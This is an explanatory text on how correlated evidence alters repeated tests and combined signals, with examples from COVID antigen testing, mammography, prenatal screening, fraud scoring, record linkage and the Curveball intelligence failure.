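For a rapid antigen test, the most important personal trait is the amount of virus in the nose, which changes over days. Soni, Herbert and Lin (2023), in *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, measured what repeat tests add under these conditions. Every 48 hours for about two weeks, volunteers across the United States used one swab for a home antigen test and mailed another to a laboratory for PCR. The analysis covered people who were uninfected and had no symptoms at the start, 154 of whom later tested positive by PCR.

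The table shows the sensitivity of one, two and three antigen tests for people who started testing during the first week of infection. It compares these figures with those calculated from the first test alone, assuming the tests are independent.

| Infected participants | One test | Two tests, observed | Two tests, if independent | Three tests, observed | Three tests, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
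| With symptoms | 82.5% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| Without symptoms | 34.4% | 55.3% | 57.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Without symptoms, excluding one-day PCR positives | 38.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Among people with symptoms, all three tests missed 5.7% of infections, about ten times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent, and the third test found almost no additional infections. Some infected people apparently kept testing negative for a reason that did not change between tests.

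Among people without symptoms, the results were close to what independence predicts. How close depends on whether the analysis includes twenty participants who had a single positive PCR test, with a negative one before and after it. None of them tested positive on an antigen test. If they were infected, they resemble the undetectable 30% in the invented example. Kost (2023) suggests in *The Impact of Repeating COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Tests on Prevalence Boundary Performance* that their PCR results may have been false positives, in which case the antigen tests were right. Without these participants, the observed figures equal or slightly exceed the prediction.

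Suppose a test detects 10% of infections when the viral load is low and 90% when it is high, and half of the infected people have a low load on the day of their first test. The sensitivity of one test is 50%, so two tests would miss 25% of cases if their results were independent given infection. If everyone's load is the same at the second test, two tests miss 41%. If the load at the second test is unrelated to the load at the first, they miss 25%. If every low load has become high and every high load low, they miss 9%. Waiting between tests therefore makes the second result more informative if the load changes in the meantime.

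Viral loads did change in the study. On the first day with a positive PCR test, more than three quarters of the infected participants without symptoms had little virus, and a single antigen test found only 9.3% of the asymptomatic infections. Adding a second test two days later raised this to 39.3%. If the second test had been independent of the first and no more sensitive, the two tests together would have found only 17.7%.

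The good agreement with the independence formula is therefore partly a coincidence. The formula assumes that every test has the same sensitivity, but later tests were often more sensitive because the virus had multiplied. This offset the lasting differences between people, which make repeat tests less useful. The two effects could balance differently for tests taken a few hours apart, which the study did not examine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now tells people with symptoms to test at least twice, and people without symptoms at least three times, with 48 hours between tests.

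Kost concluded that the third test had performed far below theory, but most of the shortfall comes from an error in his prediction. He calculated the highest prevalence at which no more than 5% of people with negative results are infected. From the study's figures, this limit is 7.4% for one test, 10.5% for two and 14.2% for three, whereas he predicted 20.6% for three. He had no clear explanation for the shortfall. He got 20.6% by squaring the proportion of cases that two tests miss, which is the correct calculation for four independent tests. For three, the prediction should be about 15.4%.

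### Who takes the second test

Repeating a test helps only if people do it. *Characteristics Influencing Adherence to SARS-CoV-2 Serial Antigen Testing* (McGarity, Pollack and colleagues, 2026) analyzed US records of tests at pharmacies and other community sites from August 2022 to January 2025. The FDA had issued a safety notice in August 2022 advising people to test again after a negative result. Of 1,742,160 episodes in which a person with symptoms had a negative antigen test, only 29,315 (1.7%) included a second test at the same pharmacy chain or testing company. The records do not include home tests, so the true share was higher.

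Of the people with symptoms who did return, 24.9% tested positive. The study had no reference test to show who was infected at the first visit, so this figure measures neither the share of infections the first test missed nor the share of people with negative results who were infected. Some people may have caught the virus between visits, which were about four days apart on average, and some of the second tests were laboratory tests, which are more sensitive than antigen tests.

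The people who returned were also a highly selected group. By the study's counts, only about 2% of episodes that began with an antigen test had a positive first result. If that test had found only a third of infections, about 4% of people with a negative result would have been infected, far below 24.9%. People probably came back because they felt worse or had been near someone with COVID-19. In a smaller set of more complete records, people who had recently been in contact with a case had 87% higher odds of following the FDA's advice on a second test.

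This is the same kind of selection that distorted the hospital's tests in the earlier example of Berkson's paradox. A pharmacist who told every customer with a negative test that they had a 25% chance of being infected would greatly exaggerate the risk for most of them. The 7,310 infections found by second tests are still a benefit of retesting, but these records can't show how many more would have turned up if everyone had returned.

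### False alarms over many rounds

The formula for missed cases also applies to healthy people. If f is the false-positive rate of one test, and results are independent among healthy people, then

P(at least one false alarm in n tests | healthy) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Positive dependence between repeated test results doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it concentrates them on fewer people. With a 10% false-positive rate, ten rounds of screening produce an average of one false alarm per healthy person. If the results are independent, about 65% of healthy people get at least one, but if the same people test positive every time, only 10% do, and they get ten each.

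Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analyses of eighteen rapid antigen tests and RT-PCR*, used the independence formula to estimate how many false alarms regular COVID-19 testing would cause at workplaces such as offshore oil platforms, where a false positive can mean a helicopter evacuation. Soni's team found a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, 14 daily tests would give 5.5% of uninfected workers at least one false alarm if the results were independent. If the false positives came from a lasting trait of particular workers, the share could be as low as 0.4%.

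Mammography has the best long-term data. A December 2025 review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, reports that US radiologists recall 10–12% of women for further examination in each round, compared with about 3–7% in European programs. Nearly all of these recalls are false alarms, so if the rounds were independent, a US woman might expect about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) estimated the actual figure from almost three million mammograms of 903,495 US women. The study excluded each woman's first mammogram, when false alarms are more common. Some women had digital mammograms, and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

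| Screening over ten years | False alarms per mammogram | At least one, if independent | At least one, Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, every year | 8.2% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Tomosynthesis, every year | 6.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Digital, every two years | 9.5% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| Tomosynthesis, every two years | 8.5% | 35.9% | 35.7% |

The 65% figure is therefore too high mainly because 10% is too high a rate for later mammograms. Assuming independence adds only about one percentage point. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of 61% after ten years of annual screening, including the first mammogram. That estimate comes from the same registries and is based mostly on film mammograms.

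Ho's team did not assume that rounds were independent. For each round, it estimated the probability of a first false alarm among women who had not yet had one, and dropped a woman's later mammograms once she had. If hₖ is that probability in round k, the chain rule gives

P(at least one in n rounds) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If some women are prone to false alarms, they tend to have one early and leave the group, so hₖ falls in later rounds. The model let hₖ depend on the round, the woman's age, her breast density, the type of mammogram and the interval between mammograms. It also included the total number of mammograms each woman had in the data, because women who keep attending may differ from women who stop, and it allowed for women who died or developed breast cancer. The women averaged only 3.3 mammograms each, so most of the evidence on late rounds comes from a minority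 who attended for many years.

Women differ a great deal in their risk of a false alarm. Among women in their forties who had a digital mammogram every year, the ten-year risk was 40% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 74% for those with heterogeneously dense breasts. But dependence has a small effect, because large differences in a small risk produce a weak correlation between rounds. Suppose half of all women have a false-positive rate of 4% per round and the other half 12.4%. The average is 8.2%, as in the first row of the table, and the correlation between any two rounds is only 0.02. Over ten rounds, 53.5% of women would have at least one false alarm, compared with 57.5% under independence. In the example with undetectable cases, the correlation between tests was 0.64.

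Comparison with earlier images also works against positive dependence between repeated mammograms. A harmless lump stays in the breast, but a radiologist who can see it on an earlier image is less likely to recall the woman for it again. In the earlier study, which used mostly film mammograms, having previous images for comparison halved the odds of a false-positive recall.

*Predicting the risk of a false positive test* found that the results of successive screens in Denmark were independent. It predicted that 15.8–21.5% of women would have at least one false alarm in ten rounds. *Comparison of cumulative false-positive risk of screening mammography* (2015) later found that, after eight screens, 41.9% of women in the United States had had at least one false alarm, compared with 16.1% in Copenhagen and 7.4% on the Danish island of Funen. The interval between screens, the type of mammogram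 and the choice between two statistical methods did not explain the gap. How readily radiologists recall women therefore probably matters much more than dependence between rounds.

For Copenhagen, the methods gave 9.6% and 10.9%, well below the observed 16.1%. One possible reason is that women with eight screens had joined the program early, when false alarms may have been more common.

Independence is a worse assumption for stool tests, because a harmless source of bleeding can cause repeated false positives. In the bowel-cancer data described earlier, the correlation between two tests among patients without cancer was 0.48. Suppose 5% of people without cancer always test positive and the rest test positive 5.2% of the time. That gives a false-positive rate of 10% and a correlation of about 0.48. After ten rounds, 44% of people without cancer would have had at least one false alarm, compared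 with 65% if the tests were independent. If personal rates instead varied smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, about 27% would have had one. The correlation between two tests is therefore not enough to predict how many people will have a false alarm over ten rounds.

*The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* simulated repeated bowel-cancer screening with and without assuming conditional independence between rounds. Dropping the assumption noticeably changed the number of false alarms, but not which factors influenced it most. The study calls for more data on how successive results depend on each other. The patients with two stool tests had symptoms, and results from healthy people tested a year or two apart may well be less correlated.

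White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, apply the independence formula to a lifetime of screening. They assume that a person follows US screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases, and that results are independent between rounds and between diseases. They estimate that 85.5% of women and 38.9% of men in their baseline groups will have at least one false positive. They call these figures lower bounds because the calculation leaves out individual risk factors, such as a family history of cancer, that may lead to more screening. But positive dependence between results would make the true figures lower than the independence formula gives, so the estimates may not be lower bounds.

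### Using the correlations in prenatal screening

All these calculations treat each test result as either positive or negative. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome, a condition caused by an extra copy of chromosome 21, can instead use the measured levels of several substances in the mother's blood and the correlations between them. The screening helps decide whom to offer a diagnostic procedure that takes cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus and carries a small risk of miscarriage.

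In the second trimester, the placental hormones hCG and inhibin A are higher on average in affected pregnancies, while the protein alpha-fetoprotein is lower. Laboratories divide each level by the median for that week of pregnancy and take the logarithm, which gives roughly bell-shaped distributions among both affected and unaffected pregnancies. The statistical model describes each group by the average and spread of every marker and the correlation between every pair. The likelihood ratio is the joint probability density of a woman's results among affected pregnancies divided by their joint density among unaffected ones. Multiplying it by the odds for her age gives her estimated risk.

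The correlations matter because hCG and inhibin A tend to be high together even in unaffected pregnancies. In a simplified version, let x and y be the two levels, in standard deviations above the unaffected average. Suppose that affected pregnancies are one standard deviation higher on both, and that the correlation is r in both groups. Then

log of the likelihood ratio = (x + y − 1) / (1 + r)

A woman with both markers two standard deviations above average has a likelihood ratio of 20 if r is zero and 8.5 if r is 0.4. If her age-based risk is 1 in 1,500, multiplying the separate ratios would raise it to 1 in 76, while the joint calculation gives 1 in 177. A clinic that offers the diagnostic procedure at a risk of 1 in 150 or higher would offer it to her only if it ignored the correlation.

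Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose one marker is usually lower in affected pregnancies and another is usually higher, but the two have a positive correlation of 0.2 in both affected and unaffected pregnancies. A result with the first marker two standard deviations below average and the second marker two above is then rarer in unaffected pregnancies than it would be if the markers were independent. With the same average shifts as before, the likelihood ratio is 43 instead of 20.

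A second measurement of the same marker can add more evidence if it is correlated with the first than if it is independent. PAPP-A, a protein from the placenta, is lower on average in affected pregnancies in the first trimester, but the difference largely disappears in the second. A second-trimester measurement provides almost no evidence on its own. However, a woman's two levels are correlated, so the later one helps to show whether her early level was low for her. If the early difference is one standard deviation, the later difference is zero and the correlation is 0.7, the two measurements together provide about as much evidence as two independent early measurements. The earlier example of the two microphones shows the same effect.

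The joint calculation requires more data than multiplying separate ratios. With four markers, it uses four averages, four spreads and six correlations for each group, or 14 numbers, compared with eight under independence. Measurements are plentiful for unaffected pregnancies but scarce for affected ones, so correlations in the affected group are harder to estimate. The bell-shaped curves also fit poorly at the extremes, so laboratories usually cap very high and very low values before calculating the ratio.

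## Why do fraud alerts go off together?

A bank that screens card payments combines signals much as a prenatal clinic combines blood markers. The latent state is whether a thief made the payment, and the signals might be a foreign country, an odd hour and a merchant the customer has never used. In a simple fraud score, each signal adds a fixed number of points, equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, to the prior log-odds. The bank holds the payment if the total passes a threshold.

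Suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that each of the three signals appears in 60% of frauds, independently of the others. Honest customers are traveling when they make 2% of their payments. Each signal then appears with a probability of 80%, and otherwise with a probability of 0.5%. Given that a customer is traveling, or is not, the signals are again independent. Over all honest payments, each signal therefore appears at a rate of

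0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 2.09%

Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.0209, or about 28.7, which adds 3.36 to the log-odds of fraud. The prior log-odds are −6.91, so a payment with all three signals scores −6.91 + 3 × 3.36 = 3.17. That is a 96% probability of fraud, and most banks would block the card.

The correct calculation needs the probability that an honest payment shows all three signals at once:

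0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.005³ = 1.024%

If the signals were independent among legitimate payments, all three would appear together at a rate of 0.0209³, or about 1 in 110,000. The actual rate is 0.01024, or about 1 in 98. Frauds show all three signals 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, so the joint likelihood ratio is 0.216/0.01024, or about 21, and the probability of fraud given all three signals is 2%. The table counts a million payments.

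| Signals present | Frauds | Honest payments | Actual probability of fraud | Probability from adding points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 964,568 | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Exactly one | 288 | 16,457 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Exactly two | 432 | 7,745 | 5.3% | 25% |
| All three | 216 | 10,230 | 2.1% | 96% |

Three alerts are weaker evidence of fraud than one alert when the bank has not yet checked the other two signals. The first alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 28.7, which gives a probability of 2.8%. It also means that the customer, if honest, is probably traveling, because 77% of honest payments with a given signal come from travelers. The second alert is then about as likely from an honest customer as from a thief, so it multiplies the odds by 0.98. The third multiplies them by 0.75, because a traveler shows it 80% of the time and a thief only 60%. Payments with exactly two signals are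 the most suspicious, since travelers usually show all three.

Correlation among the frauds could not justify the score. Even if every fraud that showed one signal also showed the other two, the joint ratio would be 0.6/0.01024, or 59, and the probability of fraud would be 5.5%.

### Other sources of correlation

Signals can be dependent because they share a cause, such as travel, or because software computes them from the same records. *JevRisk* (2026), a study of financial risk assessment with a language model, lists red flags for money laundering that code derives from each customer's transactions.

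The flags include a single cash deposit of $10,000 or more (3.0% of customers), any international wire (9.5%), and money that flows in and out in nearly equal amounts (2.5%). A car dealer who deposits $12,000 in cash and wires it to a foreign supplier can raise all three with one ordinary purchase. If the flags were independent, about 7 customers in 100,000 would raise all three.

One event can also produce many payments. A thief often uses a stolen card several times within hours, and a traveler pays for a hotel, a taxi and a dinner on the same day. If the customer in the example is still on the same trip, a second foreign payment multiplies the odds by 0.98, the same factor as a second signal on the first payment. A bank that treated ten foreign payments as ten independent alerts would multiply the odds by 28.7 ten times.

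Alerts on different accounts can be linked too. If a company starts paying its staff through a foreign bank, the same alert may go off on two hundred accounts in one morning, and an analyst who treated the alerts as independent would suspect a large criminal ring. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that in screening systems, positive correlation makes very high counts of matches more common than a model that assumes independence predicts, and that further correlated observations add little information. In crime records from Chicago, spatial clustering cut the effective number of dimensions about a hundredfold.

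Correlation can lower or raise the number of false alerts, depending on the bank's rule. In the traveler example, a bank that reviews every payment with at least one signal reviews 34,432 honest payments, compared with 61,337 if the signals were independent, because correlation concentrates the signals on fewer payments. A bank that blocks only payments with all three signals blocks 10,230 honest ones, compared with 9 under independence.

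Finally, offenders learn which signals banks watch. *JevRisk* also flags "structuring", two or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000, which catches people who stay just below the reporting threshold. Anyone who does this consistently never raises the large-deposit flag, so the two flags may be negatively correlated among launderers.

Thieves can also avoid all the signals at once. Suppose half the thieves in the example learn to shop at home, in the daytime, at merchants the customer already uses. Of 1,000 frauds, 532 would then show no signal, compared with 64 before. The probability that a payment without alerts is fraudulent would be 0.055%, about eight times the probability the old points give.

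### What studies of fraud have found

Machine-learning researchers call the method of multiplying separate likelihood ratios "naive Bayes". In *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Classification Techniques* (2002), Viaene, Derrig and colleagues tested it on 1,399 injury claims from car accidents in Massachusetts in 1993. They used 25 yes-or-no red flags that insurers know early in a claim. A senior claims manager had read each file and scored the suspicion of fraud from zero to ten.

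The team compared naive Bayes with a version that lets each signal depend on one other signal as well as on the class. Both methods smoothed their estimates to reduce errors from rare combinations. In a second round, the team added details such as the claimant's age, the delay before treatment and whether the claimant had a lawyer. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a suspicious claim scores higher than an unsuspicious one, so 50 is no better than chance.

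| Claims to detect | Signals used | Naive Bayes | One dependence per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of 4 or more (28% of claims) | Red flags only | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Suspicion of 4 or more | Red flags and details | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Suspicion of 7 or more (9% of claims) | Red flags only | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| Suspicion of 7 or more | Red flags and details | 81.1 | 79.1 |

Allowing for dependence hardly helped, and with the added details it made the results slightly worse. One reason is probably that there was too little data. Only about 123 claims had a suspicion score of 7 or more, and two signals with ten values each have 100 combinations, so most combinations contained one such claim or none.

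Naive Bayes did well although some of the details overlapped heavily. The team entered the delay before the first treatment both as a range of days and as a yes-or-no variable for whether there was any delay, and did the same for ambulance charges. Naive Bayes counted each yes-or-no variable as new evidence, although every range except the lowest already implied a yes.

The study measured only how well each method ranked the claims, and a method can rank claims well while giving poor probabilities. It also scored the methods against the claims manager's suspicion rather than proven fraud. The manager had seen the whole file, probably including many of the same red flags, so a method could score well by reproducing the manager's habits.

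Viaene, Derrig and Dedene (2004), in *A case study of applying boosting naive Bayes to claim fraud diagnosis*, returned to the Massachusetts claims and evaluated the calibration of the probabilities. They used boosting, which fits naive Bayes repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the claims it got wrong, and combines the results. They expressed the combined result as weights of evidence, so that an adjuster can see how much each flag contributed. They judged the method a valuable contribution to fraud detection. A sum of such weights can count overlapping flags for less, but it cannot make a third alert lower the score when the first two are present and raise it when they are absent.

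*Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Hidden Markov Model* (Srivastava, Kundu and colleagues, 2008) represents a cardholder's transactions as a sequence that depends on a changing hidden state. The bank fits the model to the customer's normal spending and treats a new payment as suspicious if it is very improbable given the recent ones. The model allows for dependence between successive payments, so one large purchase can make another more likely. It does not by itself distinguish a thief from a customer on an unusual trip, because both depart from normal spending.

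Three of the same researchers also co-wrote *Credit card fraud detection* (Panigrahi, Kundu and colleagues, 2009), which combines different kinds of evidence into one suspicion score using Bayesian learning and Dempster–Shafer theory. Dempster–Shafer theory can leave part of the belief uncommitted between fraud and non-fraud. Its standard combination rule also assumes independent sources, so two fraud rules that react to the same trip would still overcount the evidence.

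*TRACK* (2026) looks for money laundering by judging an account from all its transactions together. A busy honest account could trigger a false alert simply because it has more chances to produce a suspicious-looking transaction. The study tested this by adding ordinary activity to honest accounts while keeping the model and its alert threshold fixed. Versions that pick out the most telling transactions kept a low false-alert rate, without the steady rise expected if each added transaction were just another chance for a false alert. Versions that average all transactions were less stable, and their scores could shift a good deal between a short history and a full one. Averaging can also dilute a few suspicious transactions among many ordinary ones.

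Too many alerts can also overwhelm the analysts who review them. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates the workload of three detection systems at three hypothetical transaction volumes, assuming that each alert takes an analyst 20 minutes. At one of these volumes, fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day, which would require nearly 30,000 analysts working six productive hours each. A trained model set to high precision would raise about 255, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts, but it would miss most of the laundering because it flags only the most likely cases. The study does not measure how much of the difference comes from correlated rules. According to the study, analysts who cannot read every alert have to sample them arbitrarily, which biases the selection of cases. A bank that later estimated its likelihood ratios from those cases would have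 the same problem as the hospital that admitted only patients with a positive test.

### Matching identities

To find linked accounts, investigators have to decide whether two records describe the same person. This is called record linkage, and public health researchers and census offices use it too. The latent state is whether the records match, and the signals are the fields they agree on, such as name, postal code and date of birth.

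Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969, and according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) it is still the canonical approach. Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person, and the second, u, is the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people. The weight for a field is

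if it agrees: log₂(m / u)

if it disagrees: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

These are log-odds in base 2, so each point doubles the odds. The program adds the weights, accepts pairs above an upper cutoff, rejects pairs below a lower one and leaves the rest to a human reviewer. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives month of birth as an example. Two different people share it about 1 time in 12, so if m is 90%, agreement adds 3.4 points. Agreement on a rare value adds more points. Asher, Resnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage*, report that about 51,000 Americans are named Jana and 413,000 Jane, so a chance agreement on Jane is eight times as likely and its weight is three points lower.

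The sum is correct only if the fields are conditionally independent. Asher and colleagues use first name and sex to show how that assumption fails. Two different people agree on sex about half the time, so agreement adds about one point. But if two different people are both called Mary, they almost certainly agree on sex too, and the extra point doubles the odds with almost no new evidence.

Surname and ethnicity are a similar pair, especially when a company infers ethnicity from the name. Suppose two unrelated records have the same ethnicity code 30% of the time. A matching code would add 1.7 points and multiply the odds by 3.3. But if software derived the code from the surname, records with the same surname always have the same code, so the matching code should add zero points.

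Bai, Beckner and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study*, used a commercial database that guesses ethnicity in this way. They avoided counting the surname twice by using the guess only to select 18,934 people in households with a Chinese member. They then matched 509 survey participants to these people on first name, last name, postal code and age.

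Even so, the names were probably not independent. Of about 9.6 million pairs of records, around 10,000 agreed exactly on first name and 140,000 on last name. If the two were independent, about 146 pairs would agree on both, but 441 did. Some of these were true matches, but the study estimated only 196 matches in all, and removing that many still leaves about 245. Spelling may be one cause, since a record that uses the mainland Chinese system for one name probably uses it for the other. Resnick's more general explanation is that the frequency of both first and last names varies by ethnicity.

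Tromp, Méray and colleagues (2008), in *Ignoring Dependency between Linking Variables*, measured the effect on Dutch birth records. They linked 170,601 midwife records with 117,468 obstetrician records from 2003, using nine fields that included the child's expected and actual dates of birth. Two babies born on the same day usually had similar due dates, so the two date fields were strongly dependent among pairs of records from different babies. Adding the separate weights gave 16.87 points for agreement on both dates, while treating the dates as one combined field gave 13.55, so the separate weights made the evidence ten times too strong.

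This changed the decision for only 58 pairs, out of nearly 66,000 links. The other seven fields, such as the mother's date of birth and the baby's weight, usually provided enough evidence to decide. The effect was much larger with five fields.

Among all possible pairs of a midwife record and an obstetrician record, about one in 300,000 is a match, so a pair needs about 18 points to be more likely a match than not. Suppose two records agree on both dates, the postal code and the baby's sex, but not on the mother's date of birth. With the team's nine-field weights, scoring the two dates separately gives a 94% probability of a match, while scoring them together gives 60%.

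Dependence causes larger errors when the program has to estimate m and u without knowing any true matches, as in the latent class models for medical tests. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Conditional Dependence in Latent Class Models for Probabilistic Record Linkage*, linked patients from two hospitals in Indiana. In one set of 590,128 pairs that already agreed on social security number, reviewers found that 97% of a sample were true matches. The independence model used postal code, telephone number, middle initial, last name and sex, and estimated that only 44% of the pairs were matches.

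An estimated 79% of the pairs that the model classed as different people had the same last name, and 97% had the same sex, so most pairs probably belonged to the same patient. They differed mainly on postal code and telephone number, which tend to change together when someone moves. The model had apparently divided the pairs by address instead of by identity.

Two models that allowed for dependence estimated 95% and 93%, and raised the probability of ranking a true match above a false one from about 85% to 90%. More elaborate versions of both fitted the data even better but gave worse estimates, 72% and 78%. In a second set of pairs, which agreed on first and last name, the fields included social security number and date of birth. These fields are so informative that every model ranked the pairs almost perfectly.

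Xu and colleagues then simulated up to 500,000 pairs to find out when dependence matters. With moderately informative fields, the independence model ranked pairs as well as the other models did when matches and non-matches were about equally common. It did worse when one group made up more than about 90% of the pairs and the dependence was in that group. Fraud data are far more unbalanced than that. In the traveler example, honest payments make up 99.9% of the total, and the dependent signals are in that group.

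## What are several reports worth when they share one source?

A matching surname and a matching ethnicity code can count the same fact twice, and so can two people's testimony. Two friends who both expect a storm may have heard the same forecast, and two newspapers may have printed the same agency story. Such reports remain correlated even once we know the truth, such as whether the storm is coming.

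Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three ways two reports can be dependent, using the example of a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have relied on the same test results (shared evidence), one may have told the other what she found (conferring), or they may have trained in the same place and learned the same mistakes (common background). All three can produce the same correlation between reports, but they affect the value of a second report differently.

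### One forecast, many reports

In Pilditch and colleagues' example, the prior probability of a storm tomorrow is 50%. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. A friend, Alex, reports that there will be a storm, which raises the probability to 68%. It stays below 80% because Alex sometimes garbles the forecast, and the 68% figure implies that he passes it on correctly 80% of the time. Then Jessie, an equally reliable friend, also reports a storm.

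If the two friends saw separate forecasts, each report multiplies the odds by 0.68/0.32, or 2.125, and the probability rises to 82%. If they saw the same forecast, their reports are independent only given the forecast, so the calculation has to cover both things it may have predicted:

P(both report a storm | storm) = 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52

P(both report a storm | no storm) = 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

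The two reports together multiply the odds by 0.52/0.16 = 3.25, which gives 76%. For n friends who all report a storm after seeing the same forecast, the odds are

(4 × 4ⁿ + 1) / (4ⁿ + 4)

| Friends who report a storm | Separate forecasts | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

However many friends report the same forecast, the probability of a storm cannot exceed 80%, which is what the listener would believe after reading the forecast in person. Extra reports only make the listener surer of what the forecast was. After two friends report that the same forecast predicted a storm, the probability that it did is 94%. If the friends read separate forecasts, the probability that Alex's predicted a storm is only 86%, but the listener has evidence from two forecasts instead of one.

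The formula for the effective number of signals is accurate here for two reports but inaccurate for many. Among days with a storm, the correlation between two reports of one forecast is 0.26, so the formula gives 1.58 separate reports, close to the exact figure of 1.56. As more reports are added, the formula's result approaches a limit of 3.8, which would give a probability of about 95%, but the true limit is 1.8. The formula relies on normally distributed errors, and the error that the friends share is not normally distributed because the forecast is either right or wrong.

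*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) warns against double-counting with an extreme case from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man who doubts a newspaper story buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper that used the same agency story would be a slightly better check, because it could reveal a misprint, though not an error by the agency.

Rules of thumb do poorly on such cases. Some argumentation theorists recommend relying on the strongest report when reports are independent and on the weakest when they are dependent. With two equally reliable friends, both rules give 68%, which is too low whether or not the friends saw the same forecast.

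People's evidence often overlaps only in part. Suppose Alex and Jessie both read the forecast, which multiplies the odds by 4, and each also has a private reason that multiplies them by 2. From a prior of 50%, each reaches odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, or 98%, but this counts the forecast twice. Dividing by 4 corrects this and gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Similarly, Salinas and Stanford's rule for combining posteriors divides by the prior odds to avoid counting the prior twice.

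The division requires knowing what the two friends have in common. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists several of the more cautious methods engineers use to combine estimates when they don't know the overlap.

### Curveball

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, repeated reports from one informant helped convince the US government that Iraq had biological weapons. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies stated this with "high confidence" in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers. The claim was false. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, investigated the failure and published its findings in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

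According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the agencies relied largely on a claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile factories. Almost all the information about these factories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other sources supplied one report each.

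The agencies' language became more certain as the reports accumulated. In a December 2000 assessment, they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that they could not confirm production. By October 2001 analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the director of central intelligence told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units.

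The other three sources justified little of this change. One of them later withdrew his statement. In May 2002 the Defense Department issued a notice that another was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts started using it again in July. The estimate nevertheless cited "multiple sensitive sources". The WMD Commission read a sample of the President's daily briefings and found that articles there also credited several sources when the information rested very heavily on one. The commission also observed that daily reports on a topic seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same source.

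A hundred reports from one man are worth little more than his first. A liar who keeps to his story will repeat it as reliably as an honest witness, so if his first report multiplies the odds by 4, the other 99 barely change them. His confirmation of other evidence also adds little when it relies on his own earlier account. After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA described as probable mobile factories. Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts similar to those he had described, but the comparison still depended on his description. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

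A flaw in a shared source also undermines every report that relies on it. Three reports from a foreign service in 2001 and 2002 described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. All three rested on forged documents, one of which dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that day was a Friday. After the forgery was discovered, the CIA withdrew all three.

Overcounting was only part of the failure. The Defense Department never tried to verify Curveball's account, and analysts dismissed warnings about him, partly because his story fitted what they already believed. Repetition probably did the most harm among policymakers, who couldn't discount the overlap between reports because the estimate concealed it.

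### When a dependent report is worth more

So far, dependence has made a second report weaker, but conferring can make it stronger. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado show this in *Integrating dependent evidence* (2018) with two experts who examine a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that reading it halves Bailey's error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and doubles it to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

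| Reports received | Probability of sabotage, independent experts | Probability if Bailey has read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey: sabotage; Campbell: no sabotage | 50% | 60% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |

Bailey's report is stronger evidence on its own if she has read Campbell's, because it includes some of what Campbell found. Her overall error rate falls from 20% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

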